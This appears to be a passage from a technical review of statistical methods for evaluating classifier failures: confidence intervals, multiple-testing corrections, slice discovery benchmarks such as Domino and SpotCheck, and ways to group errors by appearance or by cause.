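Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these intervals on simulated tests where they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval did well at all the sample sizes they tried, down to three questions.

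Both intervals assume that the inputs are independent. Fifty photos of muddy signs from five drives give the evaluator less information than fifty from separate drives, because photos from one drive share weather, a camera and often the signs themselves. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such groups also gave inaccurate intervals when the samples were small.

The estimate also depends on how the evaluator collects the photos. AdaVision finds failures quickly by looking for images similar to earlier failures, but the error rate among those images would be far higher than the group's. The safest approach is to draw photos at random and keep all those that fit the description. If 1% of signs are muddy, finding 50 muddy ones takes about 5,000 photos, so the evaluator may want a program such as SemSlicer, or a similar one for images, to sort them.

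The program's mistakes then distort the error rate, but the evaluator can correct for them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) does this by having people check 60 examples of each attribute to estimate how often the program is right. In the earlier example of a program that tags photos for snow, only 36% of the photos it tagged showed any snow, and the classifier missed 23.6% of the tagged photos. If it misses 3.3% of signs without snow, then:

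error rate on snowy signs = (23.6% − 0.64 × 3.3%) / 0.36 = about 60%

This recovers the true rate if the program's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If the program mostly misses light snow, and light snow is easier for the classifier, the corrected rate will still be too high.

### Testing many slices

Even on fresh data, an evaluator who tests enough slices will find some that look bad by chance, so they still need to correct for the number of slices.

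Suppose the evaluator tests ten slices on 50 fresh photos each. For each slice, the p-value is the probability of at least that many misses if the true error rate were only 5%. Four slices have more than three misses:

| Slice | Misses | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 12 | below 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Stickers | 8 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Fog | 7 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Low sun | 6 | 0.038 | 0.020 |

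Without a correction, all four pass at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides 5% by the number of tests. Only mud and stickers have p-values below the resulting limit of 0.005. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with its rank × 5% / 10. It then accepts every slice up to the last one that is within its limit, which here means mud, stickers and fog. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted slices to at most 5%.

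The better choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish between flagging groups on which a model does badly and certifying groups on which it does well. They use the stricter guarantee for certifying, because wrongly declaring a group safe has worse consequences than a false alarm.

One of their examples is COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using data on 6,781 people, they examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose rate of false "high-risk" predictions was more than five percentage points above average, while limiting the expected share of wrongly flagged groups to 10%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method for the same two tasks and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure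 to flag groups.

### Checks without a new sample

Collecting new inputs is often expensive, but an evaluator can get a similar safeguard by splitting the existing data before the search, using one part to find slices and the other to measure their error rates. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for the winner's curse in experiments, notes that splitting removes the bias but widens the interval, because each part is smaller. The search also has less data, so it may miss the worst group.

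*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits its data in this way to check the weaknesses it finds in language models. It arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree, from broad skills such as algebra to narrower ones. It reports a skill as a weakness if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on that skill and on every sufficiently large branch beneath it. If a model does badly at algebra only because it does badly at abstract algebra, the method moves down the tree instead of reporting algebra as a whole.

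On the questions held back from the search, the models' accuracy on the reported weaknesses was generally below the threshold. The same was true when Zeng and colleagues found the weaknesses on one mathematics benchmark and tested them on another. These results are good evidence that the weaknesses were real, although Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct for testing many skills. Repantis and colleagues' check, JANUS, combines a test for chance with separate examples.

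Medical imaging shows why such checks matter. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports groups of chest X-rays on which accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Accuracy was not this low in groups defined by patients' recorded characteristics. In images of skin lesions, the search found a group with an accuracy of 5%, but this group had only 17 positive cases. Because of the winner's curse, a larger gap alone does not prove that the search found a real weakness. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), which extends this work, describes the lack of performance validation as a shortcoming of earlier subgroup discovery.

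If there are too few data to split, León and Anderson estimate the winner's curse and subtract it. They simulate many resamples of the data, choose the worst group in each, and measure how much worse that group looks in the resample than in the original data. The average difference estimates how much the search exaggerates how bad the worst group is. They subtract this average, along with a smaller correction for the group originally chosen. In their simulations, this reduced the bias and made the intervals more accurate.

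The method assumes a fixed list of candidate groups. This assumption suits Slice Finder, which tests conditions on the columns of a table, better than Domino, whose clusters can change when the data change.

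## How much of a known failure region the methods recover

A fresh sample can show how often a classifier fails on a group, but not whether the group is the whole failure region. To test how much of a region a slice discovery method recovers, researchers train classifiers to fail on a group they have chosen. They then run the method without giving it the group labels and compare the slices it returns with the chosen group.

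### Planting a failure

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) selected 30,000 celebrity photos in which glasses and neckties mostly appeared together, and trained a classifier on them to detect neckties. Among people without a tie, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time overall, but only about half the time if the person wore glasses. The planted failure region was people with glasses and no tie. Domino returned a slice of 69 photos, almost all of which showed such people. All ten photos that Domino ranked as most likely to belong to the slice showed them, so the researchers counted the region as identified.

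The full benchmark in the Domino paper repeats this exercise with 1,235 classifiers and three causes of failure.

| Cause | What the researchers changed in the training data | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | The class and another attribute had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 |
| Wrong labels | 1–30% of the group had the wrong label | 327 |
| Rare group | The group made up 1–10% of its class | 202 |

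Of these classifiers, 984 worked on everyday or celebrity photos, 221 on chest X-rays and 30 on recordings of brain activity. Eyuboglu and colleagues counted a planted group as identified if at least one slice had a precision above a threshold. Domino identified 36% of the groups, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

Some of the remaining 64% may not be real misses. A trained classifier can fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. The researchers therefore also simulated classifiers by drawing predictions at random. For everyday photos, these classifiers were right 75% of the time outside the planted group and 40% inside it, and they probably had no other pattern of errors to find.

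Scores were often higher on the simulated classifiers, but still far from perfect. On average, the planted group made up 57% of the top ten members of the best-matching slice for everyday photos, 76.5% for X-rays and 70% for brain recordings.

### Ten correct photos out of 300

These averages are for precision at 10, which doesn't measure extent. If the ten highest-ranked photos in a slice of stop signs all show snow, the precision at 10 is 100%, whether the slice contains all 300 snowy photos or only those ten, a recall of 3.3%. The ten photos could also all have been taken at night.

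Stanford AI Lab writes that Domino "still fails to recover over 60% of coherent slices". "Recover" here means only that Domino returned a slice that was precise enough for the benchmark, so even in the other 36%, the returned slice could have left out most of the group.

A very simple baseline sorts inputs by their correct class and the classifier's answer, so one slice contains all the false alarms and another contains all the misses. On everyday photos with a misleading correlation, it had higher precision at 10 than Domino. It works because false alarms about ties, for example, mostly involve people with glasses. But a slice of only errors cannot have a recall above the region's error rate, which was about half in that example. The baseline can therefore score well on precision at 10 while leaving out about half of the region or more.

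### Counting the whole region

Plumb and colleagues built a benchmark called SpotCheck that measures recall. Its images are drawings of simple shapes, and the classifier has to tell whether each one contains a square. Six to eight features vary from image to image, such as the presence of a circle, the colour of the square or the texture of the background. Each failure region is a combination of five to seven features, and each classifier has one to three regions. To create a region, the researchers gave every training image in it the wrong label.

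The researchers know every feature of every image, so they can list all the images in each region. They can also check that each classifier has no other important failures. The classifiers were right on 99% of images outside the planted regions and on almost none inside them.

In SpotCheck, a slice belongs to a region if its precision for that region is at least 80%, and a region is covered if the slices that belong to it have a combined recall of at least 80%. Two further measures describe the complete list of slices:

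discovery rate = regions covered / all true regions

false discovery rate = slices that belong to no region / slices returned

Suppose the stop-sign classifier has two failure regions, 300 snowy signs and 100 muddy ones, and a method returns three slices in this order:

| Slice | Photos | Snowy photos | Precision for snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Snow by day | 200 | 170 | 85% |
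| Snow at night | 80 | 80 | 100% |

The last two slices belong to the snow region. Together they contain 250 of its 300 photos, a recall of 83%, so they cover the region, although neither would have covered it alone. The muddy signs are not covered, so the discovery rate is one in two. One of the three slices, "winter", belongs to neither region, so the false discovery rate is one in three.

With both thresholds at 50%, "winter" would belong to the snow region and cover it completely. A method that returned only "winter" would get credit for finding the snow failure, even though the classifier handles half the photos in that slice well.

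If slices can be combined, a method could score well by returning thousands of slices with one photo each, so Plumb and colleagues accept at most ten. The way they calculate false discovery rates makes the methods look somewhat better than they are. They count slices only as far down the list as needed to reach the discovery rate, and they leave out classifiers for which a method found nothing.

### Results on shapes and on photographs

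The researchers tested PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Domino and Barlow on 100 SpotCheck classifiers. Barlow fits a decision tree to features from a separate image network.

They then planted failures in classifiers for photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The classifiers had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and the planted regions were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Because the task was harder, the researchers lowered both thresholds to 50%.

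| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even with the lower thresholds, the best method missed more than half of the regions in the photographs. There is no false discovery rate for COCO, because its classifiers probably have failures that nobody planted.

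The results on shapes are too optimistic a guide to real classifiers, and Plumb and colleagues warn against using them as one. One reason is that the SpotCheck classifiers got almost every image in a region wrong. A list of their errors would contain nearly the whole region, so a method mainly had to separate the regions from one another. A list of the errors on snowy stop signs would contain only 60% of the region, since the classifier recognises the other 40%. The COCO experiment was closer to the stop-sign case. The researchers kept a classifier if its recognition rate was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each region than outside, so a region could include many correct predictions.

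The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. PlaneSpot is the researchers' own method, and its ten-point lead over Domino on COCO is not much larger than the margin of error. Domino overtook Spotlight on COCO partly because it uses CLIP, whose training images probably resemble COCO photos more than they resemble drawings of squares.

A discovery rate also treats a region as either found or missed, which hides partial success. In the SpotCheck regions that each method missed, the images were distributed as follows:

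| Method | In a slice that belongs to the region | In a slice that merges regions | In a slice with too many other images | In no slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 57% | 42% | 0% |
| Spotlight | 46% | 33% | 4% | 13% |
| Domino | 38% | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| Barlow | 15% | 39% | 44% | 2% |

When Spotlight missed a region, it had still recovered 46% of its images on average, whereas PlaneSpot had recovered none. If we assume the covered regions had a recall of 80% to 100%, the average recall over all regions was 70–88% for PlaneSpot and 73–89% for Spotlight. These figures are rough because they combine averages over different sets of classifiers, but they suggest that PlaneSpot's higher discovery rate doesn't mean it recovered more of the average region.

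### What lowers recall

All four methods found a smaller share of the regions when a classifier had two or three rather than one, and their false discovery rates rose. Classifiers with more planted regions were also less likely to learn the narrow ones, which made it hard to separate the effect of the number of regions from the effect of their breadth. Plumb and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on COCO with 82 classifiers whose planted regions were all broad, such as "zebras". The discovery rates again generally fell as the number of regions rose.

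Evaluations with a single planted region therefore make the methods look better than they would on a classifier with several failure regions. They can also change how the methods rank. On COCO, Domino did better than PlaneSpot when the classifier had one broad failure region but worse when it had several. Plumb and colleagues cite research in which repairing one failure often made others worse, so a missed region matters even to an evaluator who has found another.

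Much of the difficulty with several regions comes from merging them. Suppose a method puts all 300 snowy signs and all 100 muddy ones in the same slice. Every photo in the slice belongs to a failure region, but the precision is 75% for snow and 25% for mud, so both regions count as missed. This scoring is reasonable because an evaluator who looked at the slice might conclude that the problem is anything that covers part of the sign, and never test snow and mud separately.

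Every method except Spotlight had more trouble finding narrow regions than broad ones. Each feature in SpotCheck has two equally likely values, so a region defined by seven features has about a quarter as many images as one defined by five. A few stray images can then bring a slice's precision below 80%. On COCO, with one region per classifier, all four methods did worse on groups like "elephants with people" than on groups like "zebras".

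All the methods were also less likely to find a region whose definition included whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. An evaluator whose classifier fails on signs near the edge of the photo might have the same difficulty finding that failure region.

### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

It is unlikely that every training image in a natural failure region has the wrong label. Plumb and colleagues used this method because the alternatives often failed to produce a region at all. They tried them on 50 other sets of synthetic images:

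| Treatment of the region in training | Sets in which the classifier learned the planted failures |
|---|---|
| Every label wrong | 50 |
| Each label wrong with a probability of 50% | 36 |
| Each label wrong with a probability of 30% | 5 |
| No images from the region | 0 |

The last row is surprising because missing training data is a common explanation for real failures. Recognising a square is probably so easy that the classifier could do it in combinations it had never seen. With photographs, however, the Domino benchmark produced failures by making some groups rare in the training data.

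Wrong labels may also make a region unusually easy to find. A classifier that is wrong about squares with circles and right about all other squares has to distinguish the two groups, so its embedding probably separates them. By contrast, a classifier that misses snowy signs may have learned nothing about snow. Separation in the embedding would give PlaneSpot and Spotlight an advantage in SpotCheck, because they cluster the classifier's own embedding. This explanation fits the Domino benchmark, where that embedding came closest to matching CLIP when the classifier had learned a misleading attribute. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted regions differ from natural ones.

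Some evidence suggests that the cause of a failure doesn't affect which method works best. When Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on the Domino benchmark, the methods ranked in the same order by precision at 10 for all three causes, with MCSD first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot. However, at most 30% of a group's labels were wrong in that benchmark, so the result may not carry over to SpotCheck, where all of a group's labels were wrong.

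The last three methods also rank in the reverse of their order on SpotCheck's shapes. The two tests differ in images, measures and the number of planted regions. Yu and colleagues also used CLIP embeddings in their main experiments, which may have put PlaneSpot at a disadvantage. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the method with the highest precision at 10 also recovers the most.

Researchers may not know the true extent of a failure even when they planted it themselves. If they mislabel every image of an elephant with a person, the classifier might fail only on images of people riding elephants. Accuracy on the whole group would still fall, so the group would pass the check. A method that correctly returned only the riding images would then score poorly on recall. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this problem for photographs, where they have too few labels to rule it out.

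Yu and colleagues found a more basic fault in the Domino benchmark. It lists more than one group as a failure for many of its classifiers, but the classifier did better on some of these groups than it did overall. They therefore scored each method only on the group where the classifier did worst.

A method can also find something real that nobody planted. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* describes an experiment that added two artificial marks to medical images, one recorded in the data and one hidden. Dividing the images by the recorded mark missed the much larger performance gaps that the hidden mark caused. A search without access to either label found groups that reflected those gaps. It also returned a group that matched neither mark, which the paper attributes to unknown factors in the original images. A benchmark that recognised only the planted groups would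 count this extra group as a mistake.

### Measures in recent papers

Most recent papers still rely on precision at 10. Zhang et al., whose GH-ESD method searches for failures by description, explain that true and proposed slices may split or merge, so recall depends on how one matches them. Their 90% recall for GH-ESD counts types of failure, not the members of each type. Their precision fell from 78% for the top five members of a slice to 66% for the top twenty, so it would probably be lower for a longer list.

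On some datasets, precision at 10 can no longer separate the methods. On Waterbirds, a standard test, classifiers tend to fail on land birds in front of water and water birds in front of land. Zhang et al. list four methods with a perfect score on it, including Domino and their own. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which groups errors by the concepts behind them, reports scores of 53% to 72% for Domino on Waterbirds. The two papers used different classifiers and validation photos, so scores from separate papers are not comparable even when the dataset has the same name.

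*CB-SLICE* adds a measure called matched ground-truth group frequency. Its formula divides by the size of the proposed slice, so it measures the precision of the whole slice, not recall. For one Waterbirds classifier, Domino's precision was 72% in the top ten and 17% in the whole slice. Precision at 10 can therefore be misleading about the rest of the slice as well as the rest of the region.

The paper defends this choice by arguing that a broad group may contain several distinct failures. If a classifier fails on young blond men for one reason and on blond men with rosy cheeks for another, a measure that rewards grouping all blond men together would hide the difference. This is a good objection to requiring one slice per region, but a much weaker one to SpotCheck's version of recall, which lets several slices cover a region jointly.

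Forming slices only from errors, as *CB-SLICE* does, also limits recall. Its models correctly classified roughly 80% of the land birds in front of water, so a slice made only of their errors could contain at most about 20% of that group.

Zhang et al.'s concern about matching is harder to answer. Suppose that half of all signs have snow on them, half have mud and a quarter have both, and that the classifier fails on every sign with either. One person might divide the failures into "snow" and "mud without snow", while a method might return "mud" and "snow without mud". Both pairs cover exactly the same photos. But if the first pair is treated as the correct answer, the "mud" slice has a precision of only 50% for each region, and "snow without mud" covers only half of the snow region, so the discovery rate is zero. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by planting only regions that differ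 in at least two of the same features, but natural failures may not differ in this way.

Yu and colleagues, Zhang et al. and *CB-SLICE* do not measure the share of a region's members that the slices contain. The nearest substitute is average precision, which Yu and colleagues report alongside precision at 10. It is the mean of the ranking's precision at the position of each true member, so true members far down the list lower the score.

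For example, suppose a method ranks the 80 photos of snowy signs at night first and scatters the other 220 snowy signs at random among the remaining 9,920 photos. Its precision at 10 is 100%, but its average precision is about 31%, close to the 27% of snowy signs that it ranked first.

The results of Yu and colleagues are the best current figures on the Domino benchmark:

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
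|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 40.3% | 52.4% | 38.4% |
| Domino | 29.9% | 37.7% | 31.3% |
| Spotlight | 28.9% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 21.8% | 14.3% | 18.8% |

MCSD's precision at 10 was about 61% for both rare groups and wrong labels, but its average precision was 14 points lower for wrong labels. Differences in group size may account for some of this gap. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the top ten members could not have told that MCSD ranked the rest of the group much less accurately for wrong labels.

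## Whether to group errors by resemblance or by cause

The benchmarks in the previous section define each failure region by what its images show, such as "zebras" or "people with glasses and no tie". An evaluator could instead define a region by what makes the classifier fail. The two definitions can give different extents, because the classifier can fail on similar-looking inputs for different reasons and on different-looking inputs for the same reason.

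Software testers call a wrong result a failure and the defect that causes it a fault. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) applies this distinction to neural networks. One fault can cause many failures, so a test that produces hundreds of failures may have exposed only a few faults.

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes a network that classifies gaze direction. The network had never learned to recognise an eye looking straight ahead, and it labelled some of these eyes "top centre" and others "top left". It also mislabelled some other eyes "top centre" because their gaze was close to the boundary between two classes. Grouping these errors by the incorrect label would separate some that share a cause and combine others that have different causes.

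### How the choice changes the extent

Suppose the stop-sign classifier relies on the sign's eight-sided edge. Snow hides the edge in 200 of the 300 snowy photos. Another 100 photos show graffiti, which hides the edge in 40 of them. In 50 more photos, leaves or a parked lorry hide it.

| Grouped by | Region | Photos | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Snow | 300 | 180 | 60% |
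| Resemblance | Graffiti | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| Cause | Hidden edge | 290 | 258 | 89% |

Snow and graffiti look different, so grouping by resemblance gives two regions with 400 photos between them. Grouping by cause gives one region of 290 photos. It leaves out 160 photos in which the edge is visible, of which the classifier misses only five. It adds 50 photos with leaves or lorries, which an evaluator who had heard only about snow and graffiti would not expect to be a problem.

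The choice also affects the missing mass. In the earlier example, 14 of 200 errors were the only ones of their kind. If one of the 14 was a sign behind a lorry, grouping by cause would put it with the snowy signs, and the estimate would fall from 7% to 6.5%.

### Tracing errors to training examples

The difficulty is that the evaluator does not know about the edge. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, look for causes in the training data. They want the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", which they take to mean that the same training examples affected them.

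The influence of a training example on a test example is an estimate of how much the loss on the test example would rise if somebody removed the training example and retrained the classifier. Retraining once for every training example would take far too long, so researchers use an approximation:

influence = g(training example)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(test example)

Here g is the gradient, which lists how much the loss on an example changes when each of the classifier's weights (its learned numbers) changes slightly. H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes with the weights. Multiplying a training example's gradient by the inverse of H estimates the direction in which the weights would move without that example. The influence is positive if the training example helped the classifier on the test example and negative if it hurt.

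Each test example then has a list of influences, one for every training example. Suppose there are three training photos. Their influences are −2, −3 and 0 on a missed snowy sign, −2.1, −2.9 and 0.1 on a missed sign with graffiti, and 0, 0.2 and −4 on a missed sign with faded paint. The lists for snow and graffiti are 0.17 apart, while those for snow and faded paint are 5.5 apart. The snow and graffiti errors therefore belong in the same group, even though the signs look different.

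Real lists are as long as the training set, so Wang and colleagues compress them. They give each example an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers, so that the dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence of one example on the other. They then cluster the test examples by their embeddings. In one version, the user sets a minimum size and a maximum accuracy, and the method keeps splitting groups until some meet both conditions. With a maximum accuracy of 40%, it would stop at the snowy signs, but with 30% it would split them further.

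On the benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues built for Domino, the method's precision at 10 was 2 to 25 percentage points higher than Domino's in eight of nine combinations of data type and cause. On a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, the method covered 91% of the planted regions, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was 15%, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. Both benchmarks score slices against visible groups, so these results are only indirect evidence that the members of a slice share a cause.

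A more revealing slice, from ImageNet, contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks, which no method based on ordinary resemblance would be likely to combine. Wang and colleagues looked at the training photos that most harmed predictions on the slice, and report that all of them showed a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on people looking at four photos and guessing what mattered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to work out which feature of the harmful examples is responsible.

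They also tested the method on errors with a known cause. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group, and left the test X-rays unmarked. The classifier then did badly on that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training examples carried the mark. Comparing the test errors alone could not have revealed this cause, because none of the test X-rays had the mark. But every training X-ray from that age group had it, so the result does not separate the influence of the mark from that of the age group.

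One slice of a set of news articles consisted of 45 business stories that the classifier had labelled as world news, perhaps because they named a country. The classifier's accuracy on the slice was 0%, but this may be the selection effect again, since it labelled 93% of all the articles correctly and probably recognised other business stories that named a country.

### How well influence measures cause

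Grouping by influence is closer to grouping by resemblance than it first appears. In a simplified analysis of the classifier's last layer, Wang and colleagues show that the similarity between two test examples is:

similarity = similarity of their embeddings × similarity of their errors

The error here is the correct answer minus the predicted probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a snowy stop sign a 90% probability of being a speed-limit sign, and a snowy speed-limit sign a 90% probability of being a stop sign. The errors are (0.9, −0.9) and (−0.9, 0.9), and their similarity is −1.62. The method would therefore put the two photos in different slices even if their embeddings were almost identical and snow had caused both mistakes. The method can also use earlier layers, as it did for ImageNet, so it depends less on this one embedding.

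The influence formula is also open to doubt. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. *IMU* (2025) cites research by Basu and colleagues that found the estimates are often brittle in deep networks, although later researchers have defended the estimates. According to *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025), they are especially unreliable when the training data are noisy. That is a problem for an evaluator because wrong labels are a common cause of systematic errors.

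Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence scores on small language models. They trained one model on all of their text and another without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical construction. This let them confirm that the full model had learned the fact or construction from those sentences. They then checked whether the same sentences received high influence scores. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction. Influence scores are therefore better suited to suggesting a cause than to establishing one.

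### Tracing errors to named concepts

*CB-SLICE* looks for the cause of errors in the classifier's intermediate steps. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, like "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. An evaluator can overwrite one concept and see how the prediction changes.

The method begins with the errors and calculates a score for each concept:

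expected change = P(absent) × change if set to absent + P(present) × change if set to present

The method measures the change with a standard distance between the model's old and new class probabilities. For each class, it keeps the concepts with the highest average scores. It then clusters the errors into slices whose members tend to share both their true concepts and the concepts the model predicted. It explains each slice by listing the concepts that would most affect membership if they changed.

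Grouping errors by cause separates two causes that could look the same from the model's final answers alone. In one test, each image showed two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the class was their sum. In one slice, the model answered 5 for pairs of 3s because it misread the 3 on the right as a 2. In another, it correctly read both digits as 1 but got the sum wrong. Most pairs of 1s in the training data were red, but the pairs in this slice were not, so the step that adds the digits had been trained on few examples like them.

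The two causes also suggest that the failures differ in extent. If the model misreads a certain style of 3, the failure should affect every sum with such a 3 on the right, including 0 + 3 and 1 + 3. The failure on pairs of 1s should be limited to pairs that are not red. More examples of 3s that resemble 2s might fix the first problem but would not fix the second.

The bird photos provide a more realistic case. The model labelled some land birds as water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size", a concept that went with water birds about 94% of the time. It recognised most of the land birds in front of water, so the failure region may include only those whose size it misjudges.

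The table compares CB-SLICE with Domino on concept bottleneck models that learned both steps together.

| Dataset | Precision at 10, CB-SLICE | Precision at 10, Domino | Whole-slice precision, CB-SLICE | Whole-slice precision, Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83% | 62% | 76% | 24% |
| CelebA | 84% | 64% | 66% | 53% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 91% | 86% | 86% | 40% |
| Sums of two digits | 100% | 41% | 95% | 2% |

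The gaps in whole-slice precision are large, but CB-SLICE had an advantage because the concepts available to it included those that defined the planted groups, such as the background behind a bird and the colour red. According to the paper, the method may work less well when concept labels are missing or wrong. For example, if nobody had labelled the signs for "visible edge", CB-SLICE could not have identified the hidden edge as the cause.

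The paper recommends increasing the number of slices until the clustering loss stops improving. On the digit sums, this happened at about 5 to 10 slices, the same range in which both kinds of precision levelled off. This rule is more principled than most because it doesn't require knowing the true groups. But the evidence comes from one artificial dataset, and the range is wide, since going from 5 slices to 10 halves their average size.

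If the classifier is an ordinary network, the evaluator has to train a concept bottleneck model, either separately or on top of the network. The new model may make different mistakes, in which case its slices would not describe the original classifier.

### Adding and removing the suspected cause

The most direct test of a suspected cause is to change it and see whether the errors change too. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) does this for language models that solve reasoning problems. A language model compares wrong solutions with correct ones and proposes conditions that may have led to the errors. The method then adds these conditions to problems the model solved and removes them from problems it got wrong, recalculating the correct answer where necessary.

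Several conditions may act together, so the method uses Shapley values to divide the drop in accuracy among them. A condition's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of adding the conditions. Suppose an evaluator edits photos of clear stop signs. Snow on the face of the sign lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, hiding the edge lowers it by 80, and doing both lowers it by 87. Snow accounts for 1 point if the evaluator adds it first and 7 if second, an average of 4. Hiding the edge accounts for 80 or 86, an average of 83. Hiding the edge is therefore the main cause, and the evaluator should expect graffiti that hides it to cause errors too.

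In Yang's experiments, the highest value was 0.37, for "area calculation" in a group of elementary mathematics problems. For problems about loops in computer code, the highest was 0.27, for "unconditional update". Yang repeated the analysis on samples of 5 to 40 problems and measured the overlap between the lists of conditions by dividing the number of shared conditions by the number of distinct conditions across both lists. For example, two lists of five that share four conditions would score 0.67. The average overlap was at least 0.59 for every group and sample size. The ranking was much less stable, with correlations between 0 and 0.71, so the method identifies likely conditions more reliably than it ranks them by importance.

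Some of the conditions are not really causes. For example, "logical consistency errors" describes a mistake in the reasoning, and adding such a mistake would lower accuracy no matter what led the model to make it. The method also handles only about five conditions at a time, because it has to consider every combination, and five conditions already have 32 combinations.

Still, the basic test doesn't require the training data or access to the model's internals. An evaluator could apply it to a closed image classifier by editing images to uncover the edges of snowy signs the classifier missed and cover the edges of clear signs. The evaluator must already have a candidate cause and be able to change only the edge.

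### The case for resemblance

Grouping by resemblance can supply that candidate. It works on any classifier that returns answers, and people can usually see what a group's members have in common. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) describes such a method, which groups misclassified images by appearance and leaves engineers to work out the cause.

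Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 ways of clustering errors from six networks. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them to make it fail, for example by blurring them or drawing sunglasses on a face. One of the best methods used features from VGG-16, a general image network. On average, 94.3% of the images in a cluster had the same cause, and 96.7% of the causes accounted for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. When a cause was rare among the errors, the share of causes with such a cluster fell to 85%.

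Methods using features from general image networks mostly produced purer clusters than methods using heatmaps showing which parts of the tested network affected its answer. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps can put two blurred faces in different clusters if one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes. Using information from inside the tested network therefore does not guarantee a better account of the cause.

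But the experiment defined each cause by a visible change, which favours grouping by resemblance. A mask and a hand in front of the face counted as two causes, although both may have led to errors by hiding part of the face. A method that grouped them together would have scored lower, just as it would for grouping snow with graffiti.

Internal information can also split errors with a single cause into many small groups. Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018), in *Fibres of Failure*, added random noise to handwritten digits and grouped the resulting errors by the network's internal activity. They got 37 to 41 groups, partly because they had deliberately kept the ten digits apart. The groups were still useful, because identifying which one a new noisy image belonged to and correcting the answer accordingly raised accuracy from 41% to 60%.

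*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) provides better evidence that similar-looking errors share a fault. The researchers clustered errors by image features and by the correct and predicted classes. For each of the ten largest clusters, they added 85% of the cluster's errors to the training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15%.

| Network | Remaining errors fixed in the same cluster | Errors fixed in other clusters |
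|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 67% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

Errors in the same cluster evidently have more in common than errors in different clusters. Part of the difference may come from the class labels, since training on many misread cats could make a network more likely to answer "cat" whatever caused the original mistakes. The fixes in other clusters could mean that some faults span several clusters, although a retrained network would probably correct some old errors anyway. The researchers estimated the number of faults by counting clusters, as Abbasishahkoo and colleagues later did. That estimate is too high if one fault often produces errors that look different, as a hidden edge would.

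## When a sample of errors is enough

Whether the evaluator groups errors by resemblance or by cause, they set the group's limits using the errors found so far, which may all come from one part of the failure region. For example, the 20 known images in which the classifier missed a stop sign all show snow at night. To test whether these errors represent the whole region, the evaluator can propose limits for it and check whether new errors of the same sort fall inside them.

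### Testing the limits on new errors

The evaluator writes down the proposed limits, then draws photos at random from the expected inputs, labels them, and picks out the errors of the same sort as the known ones. The fraction of these errors outside the limits estimates the missed share, which is the share of the region's errors that the limits leave out.

Suppose the evaluator collects 30 such errors and all of them fall inside. If the missed share were m, the probability of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest missed share that is still plausible:

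upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

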